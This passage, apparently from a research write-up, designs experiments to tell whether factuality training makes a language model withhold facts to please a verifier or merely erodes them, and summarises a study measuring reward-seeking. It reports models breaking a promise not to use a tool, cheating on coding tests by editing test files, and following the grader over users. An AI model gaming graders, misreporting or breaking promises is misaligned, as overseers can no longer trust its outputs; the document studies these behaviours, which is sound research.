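| Linear probe for the city, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Logit lens, middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain on facts left out of retraining | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

All three tests detected the hidden facts. After RMU, the probe found nothing, but the model relearned the facts very easily. The difference for NPO is smaller and could partly be noise, since Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model. Kaleem suggests that the weights may stay close to their earlier values even when a linear probe can no longer find the fact. Experimenters should therefore use at least one internal test and one relearning test before concluding that training has erased a fact.

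### Traces that survive erosion, and punishment that erases

A remaining trace of a fact doesn't prove that the model is withholding it to conform, because a fact can weaken enough to change the answer without disappearing. O'Neill and colleagues' model retained much of its knowledge of earlier facts that it got wrong, and no verifier had rejected those facts.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers can change long before its internal representations do. They trained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the other rules, although nothing penalized their use. The models could still interpret those rules when the prompt contained them, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more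 training.

A model that had learned English and French behaved similarly when its training continued in English only. It stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about that point. If French text was added back to the training data before then, the model recovered French immediately.

Finding no trace of the fact doesn't prove that the model simply forgot it, either. The verifier may first train the model to withhold the fact, and further training may then erase it. An experimenter who tests only the final model might wrongly conclude that erosion made the model stop stating the fact in the first place.

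Luo and colleagues attribute the slow loss to random noise that accumulates over many updates. When they changed the training so that it stopped pushing against the unused rules once those rules had become unlikely, the representations faded at the same rate. The time before the outputs changed was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time for the representations was inversely proportional to its square. Cutting the learning rate to a third would make the outputs take three times as long to change and the representations nine times as long.

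For the ferry experiment, this suggests using a low learning rate and running the tests at many checkpoints. If the model stops stating the fact while the trace is still strong, and the trace fades only later, then the model withheld the fact before training erased it. The exact timing may not carry over, because Luo and colleagues used supervised training and studied grammar and languages, not single facts. Penalizing a fact directly could also erase it faster than noise does.

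### Comparisons with the control runs

Eroded facts leave traces too, so comparing the model with its never-taught twin isn't enough. The experimenter also needs facts that have eroded without a verifier. One way to get them is to continue the unrelated GRPO run until that model also states only 40% of the implanted facts, then compare the facts each model no longer states. Suppose, hypothetically, that retraining on other implanted facts restores 80% of the missing facts after factuality training but only 35% after the unrelated training. Then most of the facts missing after factuality training were probably withheld.

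This comparison is somewhat biased towards conformity, because the unrelated run has to disturb the model more to reach 40%, and the extra disturbance may weaken its traces. The experimenter should therefore also compare the two runs at equal divergence, even though the unrelated run will have lost few facts at that point.

The informed-verifier run shows whether probes and lenses still work after factuality training. Its model went through that training and still states most of the facts, so the probes and lenses should detect them. If they don't, their failure to detect the punished facts doesn't show whether those facts were erased.

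The run with all forty facts masked helps distinguish conformity from general caution. A model that has become cautious in general still retains the facts it stops stating, so they will also return when the experimenter blocks "I don't know". If the model loses as many facts in the masked run as in the unmasked one, and recovers them as easily, general caution explains the result as well as conformity does. If it loses far fewer, the verifier's rejections caused many of the losses in the unmasked run, and strong traces of those facts suggest that the model is withholding them.

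## Calculating how much of the loss is conformity

Internal tests can show that a model still holds facts it has stopped stating, but not how much of the drop the verifier caused. To calculate that, an experimenter has to compare retention rates across several training runs.

### The combined design

The starting model holds two kinds of fact that the verifier will reject: implanted facts, and pretraining facts whose sources the experimenter has deleted. The experimenter makes four copies of this model. Three go through the same factuality training, one with the uninformed verifier, one with the informed verifier and one with a fact-neutral reward. The fourth gets unrelated reinforcement learning of matched strength. All four then answer the same questions about both kinds of fact.

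The conformity estimate is the retention rate under the fact-neutral reward minus the rate under the uninformed verifier:

$$C = R_{\text{neutral}} - R_{\text{uninformed}}$$

The table gives an invented example.

| Training | Implanted facts | Pretraining facts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 90% | 95% |
| Unrelated training | 60% | 95% |
| Informed verifier | 88% | 95% |
| Fact-neutral reward | 55% | 94% |
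| Uninformed verifier | 40% | 80% |

The implanted facts lose 50 points under the uninformed verifier and 35 under the neutral reward, so the estimated loss from conformity is the difference, 15 points. They lose 30 points from unrelated training alone, so most of the 35 is probably due to ordinary fragility. The pretraining facts lose 15 points under the uninformed verifier and only 1 under the neutral reward, so their estimated loss from conformity is 14 points.

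Without the neutral run, an experimenter would see a loss of 50 points for implanted facts and 15 for the other kind, and might conclude that the model conforms far more readily on implants. Subtracting the uninformed rate from the informed rate would also exaggerate the effect on implants, giving 48 points, because the informed verifier rewards the model for stating them.

Strictly, $C$ measures the effect of the verifier's rejections. It equals conformity only under these assumptions:

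- **The two runs cause equal erosion.** If the uninformed run disturbs the model more, some of the 15 points are extra erosion.
- **The neutral run involves no conformity.** If the model learns from other rejected claims to say only what the verifier accepts, some of the 35 points are conformity and the estimate is too low.
- **Rejection silences facts without erasing them.** If it also erases them, the estimate is too high. Internal and relearning tests can check this.
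- **Rejection doesn't make the model more cautious in general.** If it does, pretraining facts that the verifier accepts should become rarer too.

### Why the ranking depends on the scale

The 15 points for implants and 14 for pretraining facts look almost equal, but there are other reasonable ways to express the same results. One is to divide the drop by the neutral rate, which gives the share of surviving facts that rejection removed. Another is to compare log-odds:

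$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_{\text{neutral}}}{1-R_{\text{neutral}}} - \ln\frac{R_{\text{uninformed}}}{1-R_{\text{uninformed}}}$$

| Scale | Implanted facts | Pretraining facts |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 15 | 14 |
| Share of survivors | 27% | 15% |
| Log-odds | 0.61 | 1.37 |

Rejection affected the implants almost twice as much as the pretraining facts when measured by the share of survivors lost, but less than half as much when measured in log-odds. The ranking flips because the first measure depends only on the facts the model still states, while log-odds also depend on the missing ones. Rejection more than tripled the share of pretraining facts that were missing, from 6% to 20%, but raised the share of missing implants by only a third, from 45% to 60%.

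Research on human memory has the same problem. *Measuring forgetting* (Elliott, Isaac and Muhlert, 2014) gives the example of one group whose score falls from 80 correct answers to 50 and another whose score falls from 70 to 40. The second group loses a larger percentage of its correct answers, but the first group's errors grow by 150% and the second's by only 100%. The choice of measure also affected the results of an actual study, *To-be-forgotten information shows more relative forgetting over time than to-be-remembered information*, which compared how quickly people forgot items they had been told to remember and items they had been told to forget. An analysis of absolute losses found a difference in forgetting in one experiment but not in another, which didn't match the analysis of relative losses. The researchers favour relative losses on theoretical grounds.

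For factuality training, the best scale depends on how suppression works, which is not yet known. If rejection suppresses each surviving fact with the same probability, the share of surviving facts is the natural scale. If it lowers every fact's margin by the same amount, log-odds fit better. A drop of 1 in log-odds would take a fact that the model states 55% of the time down to 31%, but one that it states 94% of the time only down to 85%. Using log-odds for a group also assumes that its facts are alike. A group rate of 55% could mean that the model always states 22 of 40 facts and never states the other 18, in which case the group's log-odds are a poor guide to any single fact.

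Experimenters should therefore report every retention rate for both kinds of fact, so that readers can calculate whichever scale they prefer. Percentage points are a sensible main measure because they show how many answers changed. A claim that the model conforms more on one kind of fact is justified only if all three scales agree, or if the experimenter gave a good argument for one of them before seeing the results. In this example, rejection removed a similar number of points from both kinds, but we can't tell which kind it suppresses more easily.

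Better matching could avoid the problem. Elliott and colleagues recommend matching groups on how well they first learned the material, ideally below a perfect score. Here it would also help to match on retention under the neutral reward. An experimenter could use one neutral run to find pretraining facts that survive about 55% of the time, then measure them in new runs. If both kinds of fact have the same retention rate under the neutral reward, every scale gives the same ranking. However, the matched pretraining facts will probably be obscure, so the result may not apply to better-known facts.

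### Why pretraining facts can't replace the neutral run

To save computation, an experimenter might skip the neutral run and use the loss of accepted pretraining facts to estimate how much the implants would have eroded anyway. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the verifier. In the invented example, the implants lose 35 points under the neutral reward and the pretraining facts lose 1, so the method would wrongly attribute about 49 of the implants' 50 lost points to the verifier.

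Even when the assumption holds on one scale, it may fail on another. In *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) proved that it holds on every scale essentially only if assignment to the groups was as good as random, neither group would have changed without the treatment, or the population is a mixture of the two cases. In one example, they applied the change in the wage distribution in some US states between 2007 and 2015 to states that had raised their minimum wage. The method implied that, without the increase, a negative share of people would have earned about $5 to $7 an hour.

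Randomly held-out implants are a better substitute, although they may erode less than the punished ones and conformity may spread to them.

### When erosion makes suppression easier

Erosion and conformity may act together, although the split into 35 points of erosion and 15 of conformity treats them as separate causes. Suppose a fact starts with a margin of 4, unrelated updates reduce the margin by 3, and rejection reduces it by 2. Neither reduction alone is enough to change the answer, but the two together are. The model still gives the fact after the neutral run but not after the uninformed one, so the estimate counts the loss as conformity, even though rejection would not have changed the answer without the erosion.

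This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one cause depends on the other. Suppose rejection without any erosion would have left 85% of the implants. Then rejection alone lowers the total by 5 points, erosion alone lowers it by 35, and the last 10 points are lost only when both are present. Conformity accounts for 5 points if we count the interaction as erosion and 15 if we count it as conformity, and the data give no reason to prefer either choice. The estimate of 15 is still the right one if we want to know how many more facts the model would have stated after this training if the verifier had not rejected them.

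Erosion can also expose a fact to pressure from the verifier, because GRPO can act on the fact only once the model leaves it out of some answers.

An experimenter can test for an interaction between implant strength and rejection by implanting the facts at two or three strengths. If rejection removes 5 points from the strongest implants and 15 from the weakest, weaker implants are probably easier to suppress, though the choice of scale matters here too. A short run on only the questions about the punished facts would also help, because it leaves less time for unrelated updates to damage the implants.

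### Floors

If only 5% of the implanted facts remain after training with the neutral reward, rejection can remove at most 5 percentage points. We could then learn almost nothing about conformity from an estimate near zero. The floor is higher in multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right about 25% of the time.

Log-odds don't solve this, because they become unstable near 0% and 100%. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, one model almost never used a certain coding style in one test, so the estimates that included this style were very uncertain, even with about 300 samples per training run. The researchers also had to smooth their rates, because a rate of exactly zero has infinite log-odds.

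The best remedy is to test the model at many points during training and compare the runs before either reaches the floor.

### Why the run is the unit of replication

With 200 implants, a drop from 55% to 40% is a loss of 30 facts. If the facts were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 400 tries. But all 200 go through the same sequence of updates in the same model, so a run that happens to do unusual damage erases many of them together.

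Runs can differ a lot even when the only change is the random seed, which affects things like the order of the training examples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same training, of which two scored about 76 and one scored 68.7. No change to the data or the training recipe made as much difference. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the most extreme case was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

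Testing the same model more thoroughly doesn't reveal this variation. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured a side effect of training on stereotyped answers, and its size ranged from 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points across three seeds. Testing one of the models a second time changed the result by only 0.013 points.

Some training is more consistent between runs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reports five repeats of one SDF run, and the measured behaviour ended between 82% and 86% in all five. However, any two of the runs shared more than 80% of their documents, so independent runs would probably have varied more.

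Suppose each run's retention rate varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 6 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, and luck alone would produce a gap of 15 points or more in about one pair in thirteen. Adding more facts wouldn't change this. With five runs under each reward, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of only 3.8 points, and a 15-point gap becomes very hard to explain by luck.

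Implanting the facts is also a training run, and it may go unusually well or badly. It is therefore better to implant them in five separate copies of the original model, train each copy under all four conditions, and calculate $C$ separately for each copy. The spread of the five estimates shows how far to trust their average. This takes twenty runs after the implanting, so it makes sense to repeat a single condition first to see how much the results vary.

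### What different results would mean

The table lists the main patterns an experimenter might see. Each assumes that the difference is consistent across repeated runs.

| Implanted facts | Pretraining facts | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fall only under the uninformed verifier | Same | Rejection caused the loss of both; conformity is likely if internal tests still find the facts |
| Fall equally under the neutral reward and the uninformed verifier | Fall only under the uninformed verifier | The reward can suppress facts, but the implants probably eroded |
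| Fall under the neutral reward, and further under the uninformed verifier | Fall only under the uninformed verifier | Both causes contributed to the loss of implants; their shares depend on any interaction |
| Fall under the neutral reward but not under unrelated training | Any | Caution, brevity or something else in factuality training caused some of the loss |
| Nearly disappear in every run | Any | The implants were too fragile to test for conformity |
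| Fall only under the uninformed verifier | Don't fall | Rejection affects only implants, or the verifier accepts the pretraining facts from memory |
| Don't fall | Don't fall | The training was too weak, or the verifier didn't reject the facts |

### Implanting after the reward training

Another approach is to finish the reward training before implanting, so that the reward training can't erode the implant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) uses this approach to test whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any automatic system that scores the model's output.

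The method, Contrastive SDF, trains two copies of a model on synthetic documents that teach opposite beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, while the company's leadership prefers ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Both then write code, and the researchers calculate

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

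Here $f$ is the feature, such as list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is its opposite. $G$ is the grader, $D$ is the other authority, and the subscripts show what each one prefers. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

The second authority is needed because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early experiments, the researchers taught a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership only that EU law required comprehensions, and the model inferred that the leadership wanted them too.

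Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The grader gap tended to rise during the run, whether the grader was paired with the user, the leadership or EU law. Gaps between pairs of other authorities changed much less. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reports the gap in log-odds but also checks raw rates and finds the same rise.

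The effect also appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The implanted beliefs also appeared more often in the reasoning of late checkpoints, which could explain some of the rise. The rise remained when the researchers counted only answers with correct recall of the beliefs in the reasoning, but this left very few answers from the early checkpoint. All the evidence of a rise comes from one reinforcement learning run.

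The researchers validated the method on models whose tendencies they had reason to know. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap rose less in a cheating version of another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points. Højmark and colleagues also trained three models to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users, possibly because the original model already leaned towards the grader.

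### What this could tell us about factuality training

Contrastive SDF measures how strongly a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, whereas the ferry experiment tests why a particular fact disappeared. A model could have a large grader gap and still have lost the Tarnholt fact through erosion. Another model could have learned to avoid claims about ferry terminals without connecting them to a verifier. This would count as conformity, but the model would show no gap.

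The method could still show whether factuality training makes a model more inclined to conform. After that training, an experimenter would teach two copies of the model that the terminal moved to the north shore. The first copy would also learn that automatic fact-checkers have recorded the move, and the second would learn that they still list the old site by mistake. If the second copy names the north shore less often, it is probably following the fact-checkers. The second copy's training documents have to make the mistake clear, or an honest model might treat the old listing as evidence that the terminal never moved. Running the same test on the model before factuality training would show whether the training increased the gap between the copies.

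Reversing the order creates a new problem, because implanting can overwrite the reward training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* gives direct evidence of this. Before SDF, the three models trained to please an authority acted on its wishes in 67% to 72% of test cases. After SDF, they did so in only 37% to 46%, though they still favoured that authority about three times as often as either of the others. Redwood's gpt-oss-120b model had learned in training to cheat by editing the test file. After SDF, it did this in only 2% of cases, no more than the original model after the same SDF, though it still got an impossible test to pass more often (39% against 16%).

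If implanting weakens a habit of conforming, both copies will conform less, and the gap between them will understate what the factuality training taught. The experimenter should therefore test the trained behaviour again after implanting, as these researchers did.

SDF can damage other abilities too. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research reports that 2% to 10% of gpt-oss-120b's answers trailed off into gibberish after SDF, apparently because the model had partly forgotten how to end an answer. A verifier could easily count the gibberish as unsupported claims, so these answers need to be handled separately.

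Putting the beliefs in the prompt may require less training. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned a model once to believe tagged facts, instead of doing a separate run for each fact. Their model came close to ordinary SDF on some tests and fell short on others, but its belief kept increasing as they trained it on more facts. An experimenter could use such a model to test many facts and many beliefs about the verifier. But the model would still need fine-tuning to learn to believe tagged facts. If the experimenter did this before the factuality training, the factuality training could erode what the model had learned. Doing it afterwards could overwrite the behaviour under study.
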